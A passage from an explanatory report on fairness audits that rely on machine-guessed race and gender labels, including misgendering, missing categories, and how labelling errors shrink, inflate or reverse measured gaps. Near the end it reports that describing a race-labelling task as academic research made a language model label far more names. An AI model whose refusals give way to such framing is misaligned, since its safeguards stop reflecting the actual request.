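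The classifier had scored 87.4% for race on its own test set, but that set again contained only pictures the three models agreed on, so the human check is the better guide to performance on ordinary web images.

People and the classifier both had trouble telling White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart, and East Asian faces from Southeast Asian ones. The two people also disagreed with each other about Black and Latino faces, and about Middle Eastern and South Asian ones. More capable models may not remove these disagreements, because a photograph often doesn't contain enough information to settle them.

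For gender, by contrast, the classifier never labelled a person male when a human annotator had chosen female, or the reverse, in the same 648 pictures. The two disagreed only about whether a picture was unclear or showed both men and women.

### Small, hidden and badly cropped people

Test collections mostly contain recognisable faces. FairFace, for example, has no face smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. Accuracy falls in pictures where people are tiny, turned away or partly hidden.

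Girrbach and colleagues found that automatic gender labels were unreliable when either side of the box around a person was shorter than 30 pixels. Below that size, accuracy against human labels dropped under 90%. The researchers removed everyone that small, more than a quarter of the people detected, which cut the total from 277 million to 200 million.

Removing them has a cost too, because people in the background of a picture may differ from those in the foreground.

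Girrbach and colleagues' classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. It was more cautious about race, which it labeled "unclear" more often than the human annotators did.

Mistakes can also happen before labelling, when a separate program finds the people in each image. In a check of 200 images, one annotator found that the program had missed someone in 7.5% and had drawn a box around something that wasn't a person in another 10%. A gender label given to an object, such as a statue or a coat on a hook, is still counted in the totals.

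Good pictures improve accuracy. In OpenAI's 2021 test, CLIP got the gender of every member of the US Congress right. OpenAI attributed this to clear, high-quality photographs with the person in the centre. A bank with passport-style photographs could reasonably hope for accuracy near the top of the published range, but a shop with security footage could not.

### Which group a model falls back on

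Overall accuracy doesn't show where the wrong labels go. Suppose a labeller sees 300 faces, 100 from each of three groups, and gives these labels:

| True group | Labelled White | Labelled Latino | Labelled Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Latino | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Middle Eastern | 40 | 6 | 54 |
| Total | 171 | 68 | 61 |

This invented labeller is right 210 times, or 70%. A second labeller could also be 70% accurate by getting 70 right in each group and splitting its mistakes evenly between the other two. It would correctly count 100 people in each group, while the first counts 171 people as white because it defaults to "White" in uncertain cases.

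Wu and colleagues report the share of each group labelled correctly, which gives only the diagonal of the confusion matrix. A model that labelled everyone Asian would score 100% on this measure for Asian faces. MiniCPM-V recognised 98% of Asian faces and 50% of white ones, which would fit either a model that labels too many people Asian or one that puts many white people in "others". An auditor needs the whole matrix to tell which.

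When a study has no confusion matrix, averages across groups can partly show where the errors fall. LLaVA-NeXT chose the right age band for 54.3% of the people in AlDahoul and colleagues' test, but its average accuracy across the five bands was 68%. It must therefore have done badly in the largest band, ages 20 to 39, where it can have labelled at most about 54% of people correctly. It must have put the rest in a younger or older band.

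The gender that models default to depends on the picture. When models were required to label the gender of workers whose faces were hidden, they mostly answered "male". But on the visible faces in UTKFace, most of Wu and colleagues' models missed more men than women. A model used to label a collection could therefore overcount men in some parts and women in others.

Training data can also bias a model towards one gender label. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same network on different face collections. The version trained on LFWA+, a set of newspaper photographs, was strongly biased towards "male". The version trained on CelebA, which contains more women than men, tended towards "female".

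Dropping uncertain labels may not solve the problem. When Girrbach and colleagues kept only the race labels that their classifier gave with high confidence, the remaining labels were more precise, but a larger proportion of people were labelled white, presumably because the classifier was less sure about other groups. They ultimately kept all the labels.

### More accurate models can be less even

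Choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy doesn't ensure equal accuracy across groups. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) had more than 100 versions of CLIP predict sex on FairFace and compared the results across the dataset's seven racial groups. The more accurate versions tended to be less even on all three measures used, including the gap between races in how often the model correctly recognised people of a given sex.

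The accuracy gap between two groups can widen even when accuracy improves for both. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% for both groups to 98% for one and 94% for the other, the gap grows from zero to four points. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the group the model classifies least accurately, rises from 90% to 94%. But the improved model may cause more problems for an auditor who wants to compare the groups, because its error rates now differ between them.

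The training data seemed to matter. Versions of CLIP trained on a collection called CommonPool tended to be less accurate than those trained on DataComp but to have more even recognition rates across groups. Two versions trained on OpenAI's own data came closest to combining high accuracy with a small gap in recognition rates.

This pattern doesn't hold for all image models. Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more than 900 of them by training a simple classifier on each model's embeddings, using FairFace's labels, and found that the more accurate models tended to have smaller gaps in recognition rates. The trend among the CLIP versions also can't continue indefinitely, because a model that labelled everyone correctly would have no gap.

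Larger models do not reliably have smaller accuracy gaps. Tan and colleagues averaged the gaps of several model families over five tests, which included hair and bird species as well as gender and race. For Gemma 3, the average gap fell from 10.5 percentage points in the smallest model to 2.1 in the middle one, then rose to 3.2 in the largest. For Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 2.9 to 7.7 and then fell to 3.4 as model size increased. Switching to a different family generally reduced the gaps more than choosing a bigger model from the same family.

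## People whom the categories do not fit

Accuracy scores on collections such as FairFace measure agreement with annotators, who can be wrong about the people pictured. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) assigned the gender labels themselves in *VISOGENDER*, a test with 690 pictures of people at work. They had no contact with the people pictured and warn that some labels may differ from how those people identify.

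Strangers often misjudge the gender of transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. This group includes non-binary people, who don't fit the categories of man and woman. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) cites a survey in which 59% of non-binary people said that others misgendered them (took them for the wrong gender) every day, compared with 25% of transgender people who identified as men or women. If annotators make such mistakes, a labeller that repeats them will be scored as correct.

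### Tests against people's own descriptions

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) compared gender labels from four commercial services with how people identified themselves on Instagram. The researchers collected 2,450 photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had attached to their own posts, and kept only pictures with one clear, unfiltered face. The table shows the share each service got right, with "male" as the correct answer for trans men and "female" for trans women.

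| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

On average, the services mislabelled nearly 30% of the trans men, compared with 2.4% of the people tagged #man. The services offered only two gender labels, and neither fit people tagged with the other three hashtags, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. The researchers therefore set the services' accuracy for these groups at 0% without counting.

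These errors would barely change the score on an ordinary accuracy test. If 1% of the people tested were transgender men and women, and the services performed as they did here, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

The hashtags are imperfect labels, because trans men who tag a photograph #transman may look different from those who don't, and some people tagged #man may be transgender too. The figures are also dated, since they describe commercial software from 2019 and not vision-language models.

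Another older experiment, *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (Wu, Protopapas and colleagues, 2020), added a third category. A classifier with two labels was 94.4% accurate on a standard test but only 51.7% accurate on a new collection that included LGBTQ and non-binary people. Much of that drop was unavoidable, because a classifier with two labels is wrong about every non-binary person. Retraining with a non-binary label raised accuracy to 90.4%. But the non-binary pictures showed only 67 people, all public figures listed on Wikipedia, with about 30 pictures each. If the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, the model may have learned to recognise those individuals.

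Labels can also conflict with self-descriptions in the general population. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes a check of face-analysis software on Twitter users. Among 2,433 users whose profiles contained words such as "wife" or "mother", the software labelled 82% female. Among 2,033 with words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% male. Some mismatches may come from profile pictures of somebody else.

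### What is known about vision-language models

Comparable error rates for transgender people are hard to find for current vision-language models. The closest evidence comes from *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* by Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025). They paid people around the world for photographs of themselves and asked for their pronouns, collecting 10,318 images of 1,981 people. They then tested CLIP and BLIP-2, which are both several years old.

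CLIP often misgendered people whose hair didn't match gender stereotypes, such as long-haired people who use "he". BLIP-2 got the pronoun wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". Neither result gives an error rate for transgender people, because pronouns don't show whether someone is transgender. A trans woman and any other woman may both use "she". Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns over gender identity because people usually make their pronouns public, while gender identity can be sensitive.

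Adding "non-binary" to the permitted answers doesn't solve the problem. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that InternVL2-8B, when allowed to label people in AI-generated pictures "nonbinary", did so for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. These people are invented, but the result shows that the model rarely uses the label. Even a model that used it more often would have only appearance to go on, and non-binary people have no shared appearance.

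A neutral label doesn't identify these people either. When Xiang and colleagues included unspecified gender among the gender descriptions they gave CLIP, it assigned that description to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". Girrbach and colleagues state that their labels for web images, which include "unclear", don't cover non-binary gender. An audit based on those labels would count most non-binary people as men or women.

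*Refusal as Silence* (2024) found that GPT-4V refused to label gender more often when the prompt used a transgender or non-binary persona, but that test varied the persona, not the people pictured.

### Mixed heritage and missing racial groups

Tests of race labelling usually allow one race per face. Narayan and colleagues, for example, ask "What is the race of the person in this image?" and accept one of four answers. For someone with a Black mother and a white father, the best available answer may be "Other", and some of the questions don't include that option.

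FairFace's final seven groups leave out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, although Kärkkäinen and Joo started from a US census list that included both. A labeller limited to those seven therefore always mislabels people from the two missing groups, just as the gender services always mislabelled non-binary people.

Racial categories also change over time. According to *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), US censuses from 1850 to 1920, except in 1900, told enumerators to distinguish people of full African ancestry from those of mixed ancestry. Observers at the time considered this subjective. Between 1910 and 1930, seventeen states adopted or amended laws along the lines of the "one-drop rule", which classed anyone with known Black ancestry as Black. Categories also differ between countries. Brazil's census has a category for people of mixed ancestry, *pardo*, that has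 no direct counterpart on the US form. A model that uses American categories may therefore label a Brazilian in a way that neither the person nor their neighbours would recognise.

Perceived race depends partly on the observer. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites research showing that people's own identity affects how they classify others, and that observers agree more about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned ones.

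In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), 19 people each judged the race of 300 AI-generated faces, 50 for each of six racial groups. They called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and split Latino faces almost evenly between Latino and Middle Eastern. The researchers concluded that people can reliably label Asian, Black and white faces, but not faces from the other three groups. The "correct" race was the one named in the prompt used to generate the face, so the image generators may have caused some of the confusion.

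*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the documentation for image collections rarely explains how the creators chose their race and gender categories, which gives a false impression of objectivity. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* and urge creators to explain the history of their categories and their own part in applying them.

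Xiang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking about ancestry instead of race. People could choose more than one of 20 regions. The analysis counts them in each region they chose, so the group totals add up to more than the number of people. An auditor still has to decide whether to report people of mixed ancestry separately.

### The objection to assigning gender by machine

Keyes's criticism of automatic gender recognition goes beyond its accuracy. Keyes examined 58 research papers on the subject, published between 1995 and 2017, and found that 95% treated gender as having only two categories and 72% treated it as unchangeable. One objection is that errors concentrated on one group amount to discrimination, even if the average error rate is low. Another is that the errors cause harm when the systems are used. For example, Keyes describes proposals for systems that alert staff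 when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet, which could expose transgender people to violence.

Better training data might reduce those errors, but it wouldn't answer Keyes's main objection, which is that these systems assign gender from outside. Being transgender means knowing one's own gender better than the people who assigned it. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

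For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in tech, about automatic gender recognition. The participants' views were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and worried about privacy and being misgendered by machines. The sample is too small to show how common these concerns are.

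A correct label may sometimes be welcome. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker give the example of a trans woman who posted a selfie on a day when she felt distressed about her gender. The services labelled the picture "lady" and "girl", and the researchers suggest she might have found these labels affirming.

Only some parts of the objection apply to fairness audits. The labels still assign gender without consent, and they leave non-binary people out of the results, so the audit can't detect whether the audited model treats them badly. But if the auditor deletes the labels after counting, nobody is shown a wrong label or refused entry to a toilet because of one.

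Keyes recommends first checking whether gender is needed at all, then asking people or using what they have already disclosed instead of inferring it from images. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman and Brubaker would prefer labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". Such labels would help explain why a face-recognition system fails on certain pictures, but they can't show whether a company treats women worse than men.

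Giving up gender data entirely would have a drawback too, because some useful audits depend on it. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, criticise careless uses of gender in search and recommendation systems but defend some audits. Their example is a Spotify study of whether the service's recommendations treated female musicians fairly. It found that recommendations included slightly more women than users' own choices did, and that recommending more women was associated with users listening to women more later. This supports collecting gender data, though not necessarily guessing it from photographs.

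### When perceived labels are right, and when they are not

The main reply to the critics is that perceived labels suit questions about people who discriminate on sight.

Suppose a home-rental site shows hosts a photograph of each guest before they accept a booking. Of 1,000 guests, 200 identify as Black. Hosts see 160 of those 200 as Black and 40 as white or something else. They accept 60% of the guests they see as Black and 80% of everyone else. The company running the site wants to measure how much the hosts discriminate.

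| Label used | Black guests accepted | Other guests accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 96 of 160 (60%) | 672 of 840 (80%) | 20 points |
| Self-identified | 128 of 200 (64%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 16 points |

Perceived labels give the correct answer of 20 points. Self-identified labels give 16 points, which understates the hosts' behaviour because these labels include 40 people whom the hosts did not see as Black. But 16 points is the right answer if the site wants to know how much harder it is for people who identify as Black to book a room. Machine labels are suitable for measuring the hosts' behaviour only if they match what hosts see, which the site could check by asking people similar to its hosts to label a sample of the photographs.

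Other questions, such as how often a gender recognition system wrongly refuses women a discount, need self-identified labels. On one International Women's Day, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. If such a machine performed like the average service in the 2019 Instagram test, it would refuse the discount to 12.7% of trans women and 1.7% of people tagged #woman.

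An auditor who relied on annotators' impressions could miss these errors completely. If the annotators also took the refused trans women for men, the audit would count the refusals as correct. A second model might well make the same mistake, so the labels have to come from the women themselves.

Collecting such labels properly is expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 on images and about $450,000 on checks, legal work and software, or roughly $74 for each image they kept, not counting their own staff's time. Self-reports can also be false. The researchers removed 3,848 images because they suspected the sender was not the person pictured. They also note that paying more to hard-to-recruit groups gives people a reason to misrepresent themselves.

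### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a compromise based on how people can object when someone misgenders them. In their design, a model labels the user's photograph and shows the result. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and that answer overrides the model's.

If the user doesn't respond, the model's label stands, so anyone who is slow or distracted keeps it even if it is wrong. The label also stands if the user types a word that isn't on the list. Someone who enters "agender" would keep the original "man" or "woman" unless the developers had added that option.

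The proposal only works if the person is present and willing to respond, which Quaresmini and Zanotti think is realistic mainly in phone apps. They also say the label must not decide who gets a service or benefit. Otherwise, people would have a reason to lie, and those who failed to correct a mistake would lose out. This condition would rule out the Berlin ticket discount and the screening at Giggle, a women-only app that used gender recognition to vet new members. Giggle's software accepted a trans woman, but a human reviewer later blocked her.

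An obvious objection to the design is that the app could simply ask users for their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that their design is slower and less automatic, but argue that fairness justifies this. With users' permission, the corrections could also help to train a better model, since the current one starts with no examples labelled non-binary. They acknowledge that the burden of correcting mistakes falls mostly on the people whom the model misgenders, which may be unjust. They have built a prototype but have not published a test of how many people correct a wrong label in time.

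Most audits cannot use this kind of correction, because an organisation with only an archive of pictures has no way to ask the people in them. If it could reach everyone in its photographs, it could ask for their gender or race directly instead of inferring it.

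## How labelling errors distort measurements of fairness

Wang and colleagues warn that labelling errors can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. The direction of the distortion depends mainly on whether the people the labeller mislabels had different outcomes from the people it labels correctly.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

The simplest case has two groups and outcome-independent errors. This means that, within each true group, mislabelled people have the same outcomes on average as correctly labelled people. Suppose a lender approves a share a of the majority and a share b of the minority. Of the people labelled "majority", a share e1 really belong to the minority. Of the people labelled "minority", a share e2 really belong to the majority. Each labelled group is a mixture, so its approval rate is a weighted average of the two true rates:

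rate for people labelled majority = (1 − e1) × a + e1 × b

rate for people labelled minority = (1 − e2) × b + e2 × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (1 − e1 − e2) × (a − b)

The true gap is a − b, so any errors of this kind make the measured gap too small. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove the same result in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*.

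For example, a lender might have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority. It approves 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority. The labeller correctly labels 90% of the minority but mislabels 5% of the majority as minority.

| Label | Majority members | Minority members | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 855 | 10 | 690 of 865 | 79.8% |
| Minority | 45 | 90 | 90 of 135 | 66.7% |

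The labeller is right about 945 people, or 94.5%. But a third of the people it labels as minority belong to the majority, because it mislabels 5% of the majority, and that is a large number compared with the size of the minority. Here e1 is 0.012 and e2 is 0.333, so the measured gap is 13.1 points when the true gap is 20.

This distortion gets worse as the minority gets smaller. The next table varies only the size of the minority; the labeller and the true gap of 20 points stay the same.

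| Minority's share of applicants | Labeller's overall accuracy | Share of "minority" labels that are wrong | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 5% | 17.0 points |
| 10% | 94.5% | 33% | 13.1 points |
| 1% | 95.0% | 85% | 3.1 points |

Overall accuracy rises slightly from the first row to the last, while the measured gap almost disappears. An accuracy score from FairFace, which has similar numbers of people in each racial group, is therefore a poor guide to how much the measured gap will shrink in a population where one group is small. Collecting more photographs doesn't prevent the shrinkage, because it doesn't change e1 or e2.

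Outcome-independent errors can't create a gap between two groups that the lender treats equally, because the measured gap is a multiple of the true gap, which is zero. They also can't reverse a gap unless e1 and e2 add up to more than 1, which would mean the labels were worse than random guesses.

The error is also proportional to the true gap. The labeller in the first table would understate a 20-point gap by 6.9 points but a 2-point gap by only 0.7. Zhu and colleagues conclude that auditors should trust uncorrected labels only if the labeller is accurate and the true gap is small. They add that these conditions are often not met, because people usually measure fairness when they already suspect a problem.

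### Errors tied to the outcome

In the loan example from Chen and colleagues, the labelling errors depend on the outcome. The lender approved everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, which gave a true gap of 40 points between the approval rates of groups A and B. Suppose an analyst doesn't know which group each person belongs to, and so labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B.

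| Label | Group A members | Group B members | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 100% |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0% |

The measured gap is 100 points. Three in ten people in each labelled group belong to the other, so the shrinkage formula would give a gap of 16 points. The formula fails here because the analyst mislabelled every B member who got a loan and every A member who was refused, and labelled everyone else correctly.

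In a second version, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. Group B still has a lower overall approval rate, 45% against 55%, because most of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. Labelling applicants by neighbourhood increases the measured gap from 10 points to 46.

Both effects appear in real data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) studied 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of their age and gender in their ZIP code, then inferred each voter's race from name and address.

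| Method | Black–white gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Race as stated by voters | $2.66 |
| Guessed race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Guessed race | $3.42 |

For the middle row, the researchers replaced each person's premium with the average for that person's true racial group. Mislabelled people then had the same premium as everyone else in their true group, so the errors were outcome-independent, and the measured gap shrank by 94 cents. When the researchers restored the actual premiums, the errors tied to price added $1.71 to the gap, making the final figure too high.

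The labeller's guesses and the premiums both depended on where people lived. A Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled "white", and premiums tend to be lower there. Adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap in premiums but did not remove the distortion. The gap was still $2.27 using guessed race, compared with $1.74 using stated race.

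### When the labeller and the audited model use the same cue

A photograph of a face doesn't show an address, so a labeller given only the photograph avoids that problem. But it may rely on a visible feature that also affects the audited model, such as hair length.

*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* names hairstyle as a main cause of errors in both gender classification and face recognition (deciding whether two photographs show the same person). Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, tested whether the two kinds of error affect the same photographs. They ran three gender classifiers and two face-recognition systems on about 127,000 mugshot-style pictures of Black and white men and women.

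If a classifier got a person's gender wrong in some photographs but not in others, the recognition systems were more likely to fail to match that person's photographs. The researchers suggest that unusual hair length and poor exposure may explain why all three classifiers got some pictures wrong, but they did not test either explanation.

This invented example shows how labelling errors could affect an audit. An office door unlocks when it recognises an employee's face. It fails for 3% of the 1,000 men, 2% of the 800 women with long hair and 20% of the 200 women with short hair. An auditor uses a gender labeller that labels some short-haired women as men and everyone else correctly.

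| Labels | Failures for "women" | Failures for "men" | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | +2.6 points |
| A quarter of short-haired women labelled as men | 46 of 950 (4.8%) | 40 of 1,050 (3.8%) | +1.0 point |
| Half of short-haired women labelled as men | 36 of 900 (4.0%) | 50 of 1,100 (4.5%) | −0.5 points |

In the second row, the labels are 97.5% accurate, yet the measured gap is less than half the true gap. In the third row, they are 95% accurate, and the door appears to work better for women than for men. If the errors had been independent of the outcome, the same numbers of mistakes would have produced measured gaps of 2.5 and 2.4 points.

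*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* reports that a commercial classifier mislabelled a quarter of short-haired women with darker skin, but only 10% of those with lighter skin. In the collection of images it used, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women, so an audit with these labels could be much less reliable for darker-skinned women.

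The same mislabelled photographs can have a different effect on measurements of false matches, in which a face-recognition system judges two people to be the same person. Qiu and colleagues found false matches less likely when the gender classifier was wrong about one of the two photographs. If women have more false matches than men, labelling the women in these photographs as men could therefore exaggerate that gap, even while it hides the gap in failed matches.

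Smiling may be another shared cue. Zhu and colleagues audited a model that detects smiles in celebrity photographs. They labelled gender with a classifier that was about 93% accurate, then randomly switched some of its labels to imitate weaker labellers. Switching 20% of the labels in each direction should reduce the measured gap by at least 40%, even if the original labels were perfect, but the measured gap was only 30% off.

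This suggests that the classifier's mistakes inflated the gap. That would happen if the women in these pictures smiled more than the men and the classifier was more likely to label smiling people as female. When the researchers separated people who were actually smiling from those who were not, the measured gap was off by 45%, which is closer to what unrelated errors would produce.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) may have a similar problem. It examined which parts of AI-generated faces a model associates with being gay or straight, and used CLIP to divide the faces by gender, describing these labels as coarse and noisy. Hair contributed much more to the gay/straight distinction in female faces than in male ones. But if CLIP labelled some short-haired women as men, hair also affected which faces were in each group. The difference between the groups might be larger or smaller with accurate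 gender labels.

### Discarding low-confidence labels

Many analysts keep only the labels that the labeller is confident about, a method Chen and colleagues call the thresholded estimator. The analyst picks a cut-off, such as 80%, and assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above the cut-off. The analyst then excludes everyone else and compares outcomes among those who remain.

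Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error, which simplifies to this for each group:

measured rate − true rate = e × (outsiders' rate − found members' rate) − m × (missed members' rate − found members' rate)

Found members belong to the group and have its label. Missed members belong to the group but have another label or none, and m is their share of everyone who belongs to the group. Outsiders have the group's label but don't belong to it, and e is their share of everyone with that label.

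In the loan example, the outsiders and found members of group A all got loans, so the first term is zero. The missed members are 30% of the group and none of them got a loan, so the second term adds 30 points to group A's measured approval rate. By the same reasoning, group B's measured rate falls by 30 points.

Raising the cut-off usually reduces e, because fewer of the remaining labels are wrong, but it increases m, because more people drop out. The measurement improves only if the people who drop out had similar outcomes to those who stay.

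Labelling only the people whose race can be guessed with high confidence can make estimates of unfairness less accurate. Chen and colleagues used the racial make-up of neighbourhoods to guess the race of applicants in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Raising the minimum probability for assigning a label from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The estimates already exaggerated the gaps in loan approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the higher cut-off exaggerated them further.

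With a high cut-off, the only Black applicants left were those in overwhelmingly Black neighbourhoods, where Black applicants were approved less often than elsewhere. The lower cut-off did better partly because two errors happened to offset each other. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a lower cut-off as a general solution.

Something similar could happen with photographs. Suppose the labeller at the office door is unsure about all 200 short-haired women, and the auditor leaves them out. Every remaining label is correct. Among the people still counted, the door fails for 2% of women and 3% of men, so it appears to work better for women, although it really fails for them almost twice as often as for men.

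### Refusals as missing data

Each time a chat model abstains from labelling a person, that person drops out of the audit. If this happens for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the only effect is a smaller sample. Otherwise, the results can be wrong even if every label the model gives is right.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured this effect using names instead of images. The study had three language models and seven traditional tools guess the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported it themselves. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy of the ten, at 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it gave a usable label to only about half of the voters.

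Much of that high score came from leaving difficult names unlabelled. Pyethnicity, a traditional tool that labels everyone, was right for 90.0% of the voters that both tools labelled. Its accuracy rose to 94.1% when the researchers kept only the half of its labels with the highest confidence.

Haiku also left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 68% of white and 18% of Hispanic voters. Anyone relying on its labels would have concluded that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

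The researchers then used the labels to compare the average ages of white and Black voters. Because they knew everyone's stated race, they could separate the effect of missing labels from the effect of wrong ones.

| Voters included | Source of race labels | White voters' average age minus Black voters' |
|---|---|---|
| All | Voters themselves | 4.3 years |
| Those Haiku labelled | Voters themselves | 8.7 years |
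| Those Haiku labelled | Haiku | 10.3 years |

Haiku's labels overstated the age gap by 6.0 years, 4.4 of which came from leaving out voters it labelled "Unknown". The Black voters in this group were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out made Black voters seem younger. The omitted voters may have been older because distinctive first names are more common among younger people, but the study couldn't confirm that.

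Outright refusals had the opposite effect. The Black voters Haiku refused to classify were younger than average, at 47.5 years old, and leaving out only the refusals would have narrowed the age gap by 1.3 years. An auditor should therefore count "I can't tell" and "I won't answer" separately. Giving the remaining Black voters more weight wouldn't solve the problem, because they are younger than the missing Black voters as a group.

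Missing labels mattered much less for another comparison. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Haiku's labels gave a gap of 33.8 points. Unlabelled voters accounted for only about 4 of the 19 lost points, and wrong labels accounted for the rest. All the tools tested this way understated the gap, by 36% to 65%.

The share of missing labels also depends on the prompt. In a test on 200 names, Haiku labelled 50% of voters with the original wording. Describing the work as academic research raised this to 82%, but accuracy on the labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. With a third wording, Haiku labelled 1%.

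The sizes of these effects may not carry over to photographs. But image labelling could have the same problem if, for example, a model returns "unclear" more often for older faces or for people who are partly hidden. An auditor who reports only the accuracy of the labels given wouldn't notice this difference.

### Too small, too large or the wrong way round

Whether the measured gap is too small or too large depends largely on which people the labeller misses. If their outcomes are typical of their group, the measured gap is too small. If their outcomes are closer to the other group's, as with the group B members who got loans, the measured gap can be too large. If their outcomes are further from the other group's than is typical of their own group, as with the short-haired women at the office door, the measured gap shrinks more than the formula predicts and may reverse.

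Labelling errors that correlate with the outcome can also make a fair system look unfair. Suppose the door fails for 3% of men and 3% of women overall, but for 11% of short-haired women and 1% of long-haired women. If the labeller puts half of the short-haired women among the men, the measured failure rates are 3.7% for men and 2.1% for women. The company might then try to fix a bias against men that doesn't exist.

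With more than two groups, labelling errors can reverse the measured gap between two of them, even if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Say a lender approves 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 90% of group C. If 40% of the people labelled B really belong to C, the measured approval rate for B is 66%, so B seems to do better than A although it does worse. An auditor comparing two racial groups therefore needs to know how often the labeller assigns people from other groups to either of them.

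The same set of labels can overstate one gap and understate another. The guessed labels that exaggerated the Black–white premium gap in Xin and colleagues' study understated the Asian–white gap ($1.77 instead of $2.04) and the Hispanic–white gap ($3.32 instead of $3.55). In the voter study, labels from all three language models overstated the age gap between white and Black voters, while labels from the traditional tools understated it. Without knowing the true group of at least some people, an auditor usually can't tell whether a gap is overstated or understated.

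Labelling errors can change which of two models looks fairer, even when both are measured with the same labels. With two groups and errors that don't depend on the outcome, the fairer model still looks fairer, because both models' gaps shrink by the same factor. But Zhu and colleagues found a case where the order changed. They trained models to predict whether US defendants would reoffend, and guessed the defendants' race from their surnames. The guessed labels showed gaps of about 2 percentage points where the true gaps were above 10. They also made a random forest look fairer than a decision tree, when the decision tree was fairer.

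## Correcting a fairness measurement for labelling errors

An auditor can't tell from machine labels alone how far a measured gap is from the true one. To correct the measurement, the auditor has to either assume something about the labeller's mistakes or learn the true group of some people in the audit. The corrections that need the least extra data rest on the strongest assumptions, and some of them make the measurement worse when those assumptions are wrong.

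The lender from the previous section is a useful test case for correction. It had 900 majority applicants, 100 minority applicants and a true gap of 20 points, but labelling errors reduced the measured gap to 13.1 points.

### Counting people by their probabilities

Instead of assigning each person to one group, Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their group probabilities, as the CFPB did with its BISG scores. Their weighted estimator gives each group u this approval rate:

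rate for u = sum of (probability of u × outcome) ÷ sum of (probability of u)

The outcome is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one.

The lender in the earlier example approved everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30% in the poor one. Labelling people by neighbourhood gave a gap of 100 percentage points. Weighting gives approval rates of 70% and 30%, and so the correct gap of 40 points.

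With enough applicants, the error that remains in each group's rate is:

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A=u), Y | Z)] ÷ P(A=u)

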